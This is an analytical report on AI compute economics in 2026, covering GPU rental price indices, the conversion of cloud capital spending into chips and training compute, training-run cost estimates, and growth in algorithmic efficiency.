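Rents had been falling for years before 2026. The typical range for a one-year H100 contract fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By April 2026 it had risen to $2.10–2.70, still below its early 2023 level.

The largest price increases reported for 2026 come from the data of Ornn, a company that runs a market for computing capacity. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used this data to calculate that prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, as Asianet Newsable reported. Ornn builds its index from completed trades instead of list prices, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*. As that title indicates, a16z has a financial interest in the company whose figures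 it is promoting.

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports different numbers from the same analysis, with H200 rents up 143% and H100 rents up 54%. The difference may come from a mix-up over baselines. Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the most that any chip's rent exceeded a path of straight-line depreciation over six years, rather than as the change since January. A 35% rise over ten months would put the H100 about 56% above such a path, close to iXBT's figure. The same arithmetic doesn't work for the H200, so the explanation is uncertain. An increase of a third to a half is a reasonable reading for the H100.

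Starting the comparison in January also makes the price change look larger or smaller, depending on the chip. iXBT reports that spot rents for the H100 and B200 fell by about 23% in the first quarter before recovering. Tunguz gives Ornn's B200 price as $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. By 20 October it was $8.77, 280% above the March price.

Two measures of the H100's rental price published in mid-October differed widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour for completed rentals at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) and a median advertised price of $3.53. The first measure gives more weight to large rentals. The second covers 36 listings from 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those prices. The advertised price can therefore be 29% higher without either measure being wrong.

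EconoTimes doesn't name the publishers. The $2.74 could be Ornn's price, or it could come from the H100 neocloud index for which CF Benchmarks (2026) issued a methodology in July. Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The unnamed index stood at about $2.62 in mid-September. If both figures were Ornn's, its price would have fallen by a fifth in nine days. That is possible in such a volatile market, but the figures more likely come from two separate indices.

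The advertised figure of $3.53 is close to one from AIMultiple, which collects posted prices from 69 providers. AIMultiple's median for the H100 in August was $3.38, as quoted by Akash Network, a company that sells computing capacity. The similarity suggests that $3.53 is about right, even if the two samples differ.

Other publishers found smaller increases for the newer chips. Silicon Data's B200 price rose from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), also on iXBT. Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks over 200 data-centre companies, put the price of a B300 at $4.55 in late 2025 and $7.19 a year later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Amazon's cloud division raised its list price for short-term H100 reservations from $5.19 in August to $5.97 in October, according to Westenberg's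 *Is Compute the New Oil?*.

| Series | Kind of price | Chip | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Contract | H100 | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Mixed | H100 | $2.84, October 2025 | $2.80, March 2026 | −1% |
| Silicon Data | Market rental rate | H100 | Just under $2, January 2026 | Nearly $3, August 2026 | About +50% |
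| Silicon Data | Market rental rate | B200 | Just under $5, January 2026 | $5.50–5.80, August 2026 | About +10–20% |
| Ornn | Spot | B200 | $2.31, early March 2026 | $8.77, 20 October 2026 | +280% |
| Liquid Compute | Neocloud rental rate | B300 | $4.55, late 2025 | $7.19, November 2026 | +58% |
| Amazon reserved blocks | Advertised | H100 | $5.19, August 2026 | $5.97, October 2026 | +15% |

The indices were closer together in August and early September than they were early in the year. In the later period, the B200 cost $5.50–5.80 according to Silicon Data, $6.22 in AIMultiple's posted prices and $6.75 according to Ornn. Most of the difference in growth comes from Ornn's much lower prices early in the year, so a dated price is safer to quote than a percentage increase.

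The two SemiAnalysis series for the H100 are the most useful pair in the table to compare because they cover the same chip, the same months and much of the same market. The composite is an hourly average of prices from many providers, with extra weight on the largest cloud companies. It barely moved between October and March, while one-year contract prices rose 38%. On-demand prices also stayed at $2.20–3.00 until the chips sold out in February, so anyone watching only posted prices would have missed the start of the shortage.

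Ornn's spot price for the H100 fell during part of this period while contract prices rose. Ornn's trades may have covered small amounts of leftover capacity that were little use to a buyer who needed hundreds of chips for a year. Contracts cover most rental business, so contract prices are probably the better evidence for early 2026.

### Prices in late November

By 28 November the H100 cost $2.95 an hour to rent, the H200 $6.88, the B200 $9.52 and the B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The index is again unnamed, but its H200 price is close to the $6.53 attributed to Ornn at about the same time in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. If the October price of $2.74 and the 35% rise since January both came from this index too, the H100 cost about $2.03 in January and was 45% more expensive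 by late November.

Rents for the newest chips had started to fall by then. Liquid Compute's B300 price dropped 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19. TradingCenter's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports a 10% monthly fall in contract rents for the B300 and GB300. Sen reports that SpaceX cut its price for smaller groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

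The Business Times attributes some of this to tighter US rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Data centres in Asia had expected to rent to those companies and began looking for American customers instead. This kind of fall doesn't reflect better chips or lower production costs, and it may not apply to every buyer. TradingCenter reports a claim by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that rents were still rising for groups of more than about 5,000 well-connected chips. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying so, but large training runs need chips that can exchange data quickly, and the price of renting small groups doesn't measure the cost of those runs.

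New independent figures may soon help settle such disagreements. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for oil and gas, has started daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. It assesses on-demand capacity separately from capacity that the provider can interrupt. The assessments started too recently to check what happened earlier in 2026.

### Why rents rose

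Demand grew faster than supply. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing 3–4×. They caution that the two are hard to compare directly, but even the 4.6× growth in agentic capacity that Epoch AI later measured is well below 10×.

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to AI agents and to tools that generate images and video. Companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips rented older ones, and AI laboratories renewed their leases on H100s and H200s. By spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. As a result, rents on the H100, a chip from 2022, rose even while manufacturers were shipping record numbers of better chips.

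Rising memory prices restricted the supply of servers at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and SemiAnalysis says some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled purchases as a result. Higher purchase prices therefore helped raise rents by leaving fewer new servers to rent.

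This account fits the timing, since contract rents began to climb in January along with memory prices. SemiAnalysis isn't neutral, though, because it sells rental data and helps arrange rental deals. The published price data also can't show how much each cause contributed, because demand, memory and electricity supply were all changing at the same time.

### When purchase prices and rents disagree

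A purchase price pays for several years of use, while a rent pays for one hour. A temporary shortage can therefore raise rents without raising the price of the chip by nearly as much. Suppose someone buys H100 servers at $40,555 per chip and rents them out 90% of the time. At the one-year contract price of October 2025, the rent would cover the purchase in about three years:

$40,555 / ($1.70 × 8,760 hours × 0.90) ≈ 3.0 years

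At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35, an owner would take about 2.2 years to earn back the purchase price, before paying for electricity and staff. If the rental price rises, the owner earns more even if the purchase price stays the same.

The purchase price and rental price of a chip can also move in opposite directions. In July 2026, Spheron, another company that sells computing capacity, reported that second-hand H100 prices had softened as more Blackwell chips became available. H100 rents were rising at the time. Unlike a renter, a buyer of a used chip has to consider what it will earn in two or three years, when newer chips may be plentiful.

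Switching to newer chips gives an even sharper contrast. In Epoch AI's purchase prices, a GB200 provides 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, so each unit of peak arithmetic costs 43% less. The B200 is a close relative. Even if it had the full speed of the GB200, which equals about 2.5 H100s, its late-November rent would work out like this:

$9.52 / 2.5 ≈ $3.81 per H100-equivalent hour

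An hour on an H100 cost $2.95. Moving to Blackwell therefore made arithmetic 43% cheaper for a buyer but 29% more expensive for a renter at spot prices. The mix effect has changed sign, although the two figures are from different dates and the rental figure comes from an unusually tight market.

The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, but it rented for 2.3 times as much as an H100 in late November, up from 1.4 times on 7 September. Customers are probably paying the extra for its memory, so the H200's rental price is a poor guide to the cost of a training run that depends mostly on arithmetic.

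Epoch AI's purchase series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include the higher server prices of 2026 and is not evidence that buyers escaped them. Extending the series at 49% a year would assume that chip prices did not change and that buyers found another upgrade as good as Blackwell.

The most sensible price to use is the one the developer would pay for its next unit of compute. For a company building its own data centres, that is the purchase price, including the server. For Google running its own TPUs, it is the procurement cost. For a laboratory that plans to rent for a year, it is the one-year contract price, and for a small company that needs chips immediately, it is the spot price, after checking that the company can actually get them. Advertised prices are best used only to estimate what a newcomer would pay.

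An analyst measuring a trend should also use the same chip, contract length and publisher for the start and end prices. Much of the 108% difference between a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and an advertised H100 at $3.53 a year later comes from comparing a contract price with a list price.

Existing leases need to be considered separately because a change in the market price doesn't affect them until they end. SemiAnalysis found some H100 contracts renewing in early 2026 at exactly the rate agreed two or three years earlier, even though the price of a one-year contract had risen by more than a third since October.

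Once owners have bought a chip, the purchase price should no longer affect how they use it, because they can't get that money back by leaving the chip idle. If they could rent it out for $2.95 an hour, using it for their own training costs them $2.95 an hour in lost income, whatever they paid for it.

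## Turning spending into compute, and compute into training runs

An analyst can divide spending on chips by the price per unit of compute to estimate how much compute it bought. But cloud companies' capital spending also pays for land, buildings and power equipment. Chips take time to install, and the developer that trains a model often rents them from someone else. Only a small part of the original spending goes into a final training run.

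| Step | Lag after the previous step | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for the year | Companies announce plans up to a year ahead | 10–15%, from revised plans and accounting changes |
| Share that buys chips and servers | None, since both come from the same accounts | About 10 percentage points |
| Chips delivered | Weeks to a quarter | Up to 50%, depending on the price assumed |
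| Chips running | Weeks to two quarters | About 25% |
| One developer's share | Months, as new contracts start | A factor of 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Share used for research | None | About 10 percentage points |
| Share used for final training runs | About a quarter from spending to release | A factor of 2 |

These lags and errors are rough, and several rest on evidence from one or two companies.

### What capital spending includes

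According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four largest US cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, raised their combined spending plans for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Some of the changes in these plans come from accounting. In July, Microsoft cut its expected capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although CFO Dive reports that the company left its actual plans largely unchanged. Microsoft had begun spreading the cost of its buildings over a longer period, so more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases instead of finance leases. Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease to capital spending when the lease starts, but doesn't do this for an operating lease, so it can rent the same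 building and report less capital spending. Finance leases came to $7.4 billion in the third quarter, or 16% of the company's capital spending.

In October, Microsoft lowered its plan again, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This was a real delay that moves both the spending and the computing into 2027. The $170 billion must be for calendar 2026, although TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* gives it next to a forecast for Microsoft's 2027 fiscal year, which ends in June. Spending for that fiscal year would be more than $190 billion, because Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter, expected to spend over $50 billion in the second, and said it would spend more in the second half than in the first.

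The four-company total leaves out other large buyers. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs from a company that investors set up to buy the chips with $34.5 billion of debt. Lenders will release that money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Counting the whole sum on the day of the announcement would therefore include compute that didn't exist yet.

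Few companies disclose how much of their capital spending goes on AI chips. Microsoft's closest figure is for short-lived assets, which are mainly AI chips and ordinary processors. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said these assets made up about two thirds of the $41 billion it spent that quarter. The next quarter, they made up about three quarters of $45.2 billion, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Spending on short-lived assets therefore rose by about 24%, from $27.3 billion to $33.9 billion, while total capital spending rose by only 10%. Higher memory and storage prices account for some of that increase.

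Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an up-front cost of $38 billion per gigawatt for a data centre built only for AI. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, which combines capital and running costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of the cloud companies' spending goes on data-centre leases and power contracts for capacity that will open later. A share of 60–75% for servers is a reasonable assumption, but it probably varies between companies. Amazon's capital spending, for example, also covers warehouses.

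Converting server spending into a number of chips requires a price per chip, and an error in that price can be larger than any error in the share. At $40,555 per chip for a complete H100 server, $1 billion buys about 24,700 chips. At $26,000 for the chip module alone, the same money appears to buy 38,500, or 56% more. The higher price is the right one for capital spending because a cloud company has to buy the whole server.

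### Deflating the 2026 total

After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before. Multiplying that growth in spending by the growth in performance per dollar gives the growth in computing they could buy:

| What happens to price-performance | Calculation | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| Improves 49%, the 2023–2025 rate | 1.77 × 1.49 | 2.6× |
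| Stays flat | 1.77 × 1.00 | 1.77× |
| Unit prices rise 20% for the same chips | 1.77 / 1.20 | 1.5× |

All three calculations assume that chips take the same share of spending in both years. If that share rose from 60% to 70%, spending on chips would grow 2.07× instead of 1.77×, and every result would be a sixth higher. Using the October plans instead would make little difference, because their midpoint of $730 billion is about 78% above 2025 spending, or 82% if Microsoft had kept its old accounting.

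The method can be checked against 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the cloud companies' capital spending grew about 70% that year and that newly installed computing power grew 2.7×. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives 2.5×, which is close. This is a weak test, though, because the 49% rate is partly based on data from 2025, when buyers were switching to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

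Performance per dollar improved more slowly over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9×, so performance per dollar improved by about 32% a year. At that rate, the amount of compute bought would grow 2.3× in 2026.

Microsoft has put a figure on the effect of higher prices. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said in April that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion the company then planned to spend in 2026. UDN's *微軟財報／雲端營收成長40% 估今年資本支出1,900億美元因記憶體猛漲* reports that this plan was 61% above 2025, which implies spending of about $118 billion that year:

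Planned increase: $190 billion − $118 billion = $72 billion

Share from higher component prices: 25 / 72 ≈ 35%

Growth without them: 165 / 118 ≈ 1.40

About a third of Microsoft's planned increase would cover higher component prices, without which its spending would grow 40% instead of 61%. This assumes that Hood was comparing with 2025 prices. Spread over the whole budget, the extra $25 billion amounts to a price rise of about 15%. If only short-lived assets became more expensive, and they made up two thirds of the budget, their prices rose by about 25%. A 20% price rise is therefore realistic for Microsoft, although the other three companies may have bought under different supply contracts.

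Component prices could rise so much because of memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. At that share, a 50% increase in memory prices adds about 32% to the cost of a chip's components. The price of the finished chip needn't rise by as much, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

A 20% price rise didn't necessarily reduce the computing each dollar bought in 2026, because companies were still moving to better chips. On the scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.00, average performance per dollar rose from 1.60 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 2.26 in the third and 2.32 in the fourth. If it had stayed at 2.32 throughout 2026, it would still have been 10–19% above the 2025 average, depending on the value for the second quarter of 2025. Compute bought would then have grown by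 a factor of 1.9 to 2.1.

The answer from chip sales is similar. You estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e of computing power by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. The total stood at about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 and grew 2.6× over the following year.

First half of 2025: 12 − 6.7 ≈ 5.3 million H100e

First half of 2026: 12 × 2.6 − 20 ≈ 11.2 million H100e

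Chips sold in the first half of 2026 therefore had about 2.1 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier. The inputs are rounded, so the true ratio could easily be 1.8 or 2.4, and it covers all buyers, not just four companies. It is useful support for the other calculation because it comes from chip sales instead of spending plans. The amount of compute bought probably about doubled in 2026, which is closer to the result for flat price-performance than to the 2.6× that the older trend implies.

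Epoch AI says quarterly sales of computing power have grown faster than this since 2024, at 2.5× a year. That rate includes the switch to Blackwell. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of July.

### From chips sold to chips a developer can use

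Chips can't be used for training until they are installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Microsoft says it cut the time from delivery to operation by nearly half in its largest regions over the year to June 2026, and by about another 20% the following quarter for the GB300. But chip companies may record a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, so the delay between a recorded sale and a working chip can be longer than the installation time.

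You estimates how many chips were running at the end of 2025 by using the sales total from an earlier date, to allow for the delay between sale and use. A delay of one quarter gives 16 million H100e, compared with 20 million sold, and a delay of two quarters gives 12 million. The effect is large because sales are growing quickly. If sales grew slowly, almost all the chips ever sold would already be running, and the length of the delay would hardly matter.

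The next step is to work out who uses the running chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
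| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians for these developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running compute if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% if they take two. The rest served smaller AI companies, open models and recommendation systems, among other things.

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts power into computing using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. The interval for DeepMind is wider because Google also owns chips for its cloud customers and other products, and says only that about half of its AI computing goes to the cloud business.

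OpenAI's reported spending gives a check on these figures. Its computing capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. If growth was steady in percentage terms, the average was about 900,000. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year:

$16 billion / (900,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.03 per H100e-hour

This is close to what large customers were paying for H100s under contract, so the power and spending figures are consistent.

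A developer's compute can grow much faster than the industry's total. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI was buying better chips and taking a larger share of what the cloud companies had built, so its growth isn't a good guide to theirs. In You's example, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years.

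### What developers spend on compute

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 is close to $40 billion, about 92 times its spending in 2023. That is growth of 4.3× a year over roughly 3.1 years, consistent with Epoch AI's headline rate of 4× for Anthropic. The headline rate for OpenAI is 3×. Anthropic's recent growth has been faster. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and was expected to spend about $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI estimates nearly $10 billion for the third.

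OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. In 2025, growth of about 3× in spending would have fitted with its 4.5× growth in computing capacity, because better chips made each dollar go about 1.5 times as far. The same conversion may not work for 2026. If OpenAI had paid 30% more for each unit of compute, tripling its spending would have bought only 2.3 times as much:

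3 / 1.30 ≈ 2.3

The actual figure is probably somewhere in between, because many of OpenAI's chips were under contracts signed before rents rose.

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is an example of how much more a developer may pay when chips are scarce. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If the money bought only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour. The real price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but You thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. Paying a premium raises Anthropic's compute spending by a larger percentage than it raises the amount of compute the company gets.

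### Costing a training run

To price a single training run, an analyst first converts its FLOP into chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. The analyst then multiplies the chip-hours by an hourly rate, which can be based on the cost of owning or renting the chips.

For owned chips, the amortised rate is

hourly cost = server price per chip / (hours of useful life × share of hours in use) + energy

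Suppose a server costs $40,555 per chip and runs for 90% of a five-year life. The hardware then costs $1.03 per chip for each hour of use. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds 11 cents. The rental method uses a market price instead of this calculation.

| Method | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
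|---|---|---|
| Amortised over five years | 1.14 | $80 million |
| Amortised over three years | 1.83 | $128 million |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $119 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $165 million |
| Spot, late November 2026 | 2.95 | $207 million |
| Buying all the chips for a 90-day run | Not applicable | $1.3 billion |

The assumed life of the hardware changes the amortised cost by 60%, as much as the gap between many amortised and rental estimates. Five years suits an owner that expects to keep renting out old chips at good prices, as owners of H100s could in 2026, while three suits one that expects newer chips to make its current ones uncompetitive. Neither amortised cost includes the building, the network between servers or interest on the money tied up in them, which a company renting out chips has to recover through the rental price.

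A shortage also affects the two methods differently. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rental cost of the same run rose by 38%, while the amortised cost would have stayed the same for a developer that already owned its chips. A series of training costs at the rental prices of the time would therefore show a sharp rise in 2026, even if training runs had stopped growing. Amortised cost or a fixed rental price is better for comparing the size of runs over time. Rental cost is more useful for estimating what a company without chips would have to pay.

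Denain and Wu use the rental method in their study of three developers. They divide a run's FLOP by the chip's peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiply by a rental price. They repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In each repetition, they use the same rental price and utilisation for every model, because they expect market conditions to affect all the models together. This gives wider and more realistic intervals than varying the inputs separately for each model, which would let the errors partly cancel out.

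### Why the largest run no longer stands for the total

For OpenAI, we can follow the whole chain from chip sales to final training runs. Of every 100 units of computing power that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 80 were running, assuming installation took three months. OpenAI used nearly 9 of those. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which leaves about 4 units for R&D. In 2024, final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If that share held in 2025, they used about 0.4 of the original 100 units.

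The same figures give a rough total in FLOP. Using average capacity during 2025:

900,000 × 0.50 × 0.096 ≈ 43,000 H100e

43,000 × 8,760 hours × 1.42×10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 5×10^26 FLOP

This is about the size of Grok 4's training run, but it would have to cover every model that OpenAI released from that year's research. Suppose the estimate of OpenAI's capacity could be off by a factor of 1.3, the research share by 1.2, the final-run share by 2 and utilisation by 1.5. If those errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2.4, which gives a range from about 2×10^26 to 1.3×10^27. If they all went in the same direction, the factor would be 4.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs, which is also what developers disclose least.

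Denain and Wu found that final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. The two companies' budgets were $141 million and $216 million, respectively, over slightly different twelve-month periods, far smaller than OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax had the highest share, at 22.6%, but this depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them.

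MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the frontier can learn from its rivals which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its 12.3% is much closer to OpenAI's share. With only three companies, the evidence for this explanation is weak.

These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and the rest of its research 20%, final runs would account for 9.6% of the dollars but about 16% of the FLOP, which is still a small part of the total.

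If the largest training run always took 10% of a laboratory's R&D compute, multiplying it by ten would give the total. But a laboratory can change that share from one model to the next. Suppose its R&D compute budget grows by 80%, from $5 billion to $9 billion, while the share going to final runs falls from 10% to 5%. Spending on final runs then drops from $500 million to $450 million, even though the total has grown.

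The best-known case is GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's research spending rose. Epoch AI inferred the drop in compute, since OpenAI has not published the figure for either model. The inference is plausible given how training was changing.

Until 2024, developers put nearly all of a model's training compute into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Better models were usually larger and trained on more text, so their training runs needed more FLOP. Developers then began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. With reinforcement learning, a smaller model could do better on difficult problems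 than a larger model that had only been pre-trained.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the connection between FLOP and cost. Most of the work is generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves the chips' arithmetic circuits idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and their appendix gives a lower range, 1–10%. For example, if utilisation were 30% for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, each FLOP of reinforcement learning would need three times as many chip-hours.

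| | Pre-training FLOP | Reinforcement learning FLOP | Total FLOP | Chip-hours, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Smaller model | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 + 5 × 3 = 20 |

The smaller model uses half the FLOP but needs the same number of chip-hours, so at the same hourly rent it costs just as much to train. A chart of training compute would show a 50% fall even though the training cost had not changed.

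Experiments account for much of the rest of R&D spending. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data (text written by other models) and trains models that it never releases. A new method such as reinforcement learning needs many of these tests, because researchers don't yet know which problems to use, how to score the model's attempts or how the results change with scale. The compute used in these experiments improves the final model but isn't counted in its FLOP total.

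Inference for customers has also grown, taking roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, so R&D compute grew more slowly than the company's total capacity. Developers also run finished models to help build new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Such work could be counted as inference because it runs finished models, or as R&D because it supports research, so two companies with the same activities could report quite different R&D budgets.

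## What a fixed amount of compute or money buys in capability

Training compute measures how much arithmetic the developer did, not how good the resulting model is. Better methods have let developers train better models with the same number of FLOP, and users pay far less to run a model of a given quality than they did in 2023. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from about 3× to 60×, and estimates of the yearly fall in the price of using a model range from almost no change to 900×. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study holds fixed.

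### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers usually measure growth in algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of training compute yields) by choosing a level of performance and working out how much less compute a later developer needs to reach it:

efficiency gain = FLOP needed in the base year / FLOP needed now

Effective compute adjusts a training run for that gain:

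effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain since the base year

Suppose efficiency triples every year from 2023. By 2026 it has grown 27× (3 × 3 × 3), so a run of 10^25 FLOP gets the result that would have taken 2.7×10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods. That larger number is the run's effective compute. A developer in 2026 could also match a 10^25 FLOP run from 2023 with only 3.7×10^23 FLOP. If the compute in the largest runs grows 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, their effective compute grows 15× a year. Over three years, effective compute grows about 3,400×, while the FLOP count grows 125×.

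The figure of about 3× a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how much compute language models need to reach a given level of performance at predicting text. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain at about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16–60× for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something a leading model can already do.

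| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | FLOP needed in 2026 to match a 10^25 run from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 3× | 3.7×10^23 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Level of capability | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6×10^22 (8×10^19 to 10^25) |
| MIRI | Capability a leading model has already reached | 16–60× | 4.6×10^19 to 2.4×10^21 |

The last column extends each rate over three years. At 60× a year, matching the 2023 run would by then take about 33 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $100 at late-November rents. No developer has come close to that, so 60× can't have held for three years at that level of capability. It may still be right for a shorter period, because developers who follow a leader can copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs and skip experiments that failed. Much of that saving is available soon after the leader's model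 appears.

Epoch AI's range includes the possibility of no progress. Even the two central estimates, 3× and 6× a year, differ by a factor of eight after three years. A forecast stated in effective compute therefore needs a range for the efficiency gain, because uncertainty about that gain can matter more than uncertainty about the FLOP count.

The rate also depends on the level of performance chosen. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. The compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5× a year. Both rates are for image recognition and may not apply to language models.

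Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, make training efficiency harder to isolate because they can improve an answer by generating more tokens, without any change in training. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task by using more inference, extra inference is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also make new tasks possible. If a study compares an older model that answers immediately with a newer one that writes 10,000 tokens first, its estimate of training progress may include gains that come from the extra tokens, which users pay for with every question. A fair comparison of training methods needs to fix the number of tokens as well as the test score.

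### Cheaper access and a moving frontier

Efficiency gains let small developers reach old capabilities (the access effect) and large developers reach new ones, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. On a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the curve moves left over time because each level of performance costs less, and up because each budget buys more performance.

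Suppose a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on a training run and a startup spends $10 million. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, each dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute every year. The startup reaches the laboratory's original level after

log(100) / log(1.49 × 3) ≈ 3.1 years

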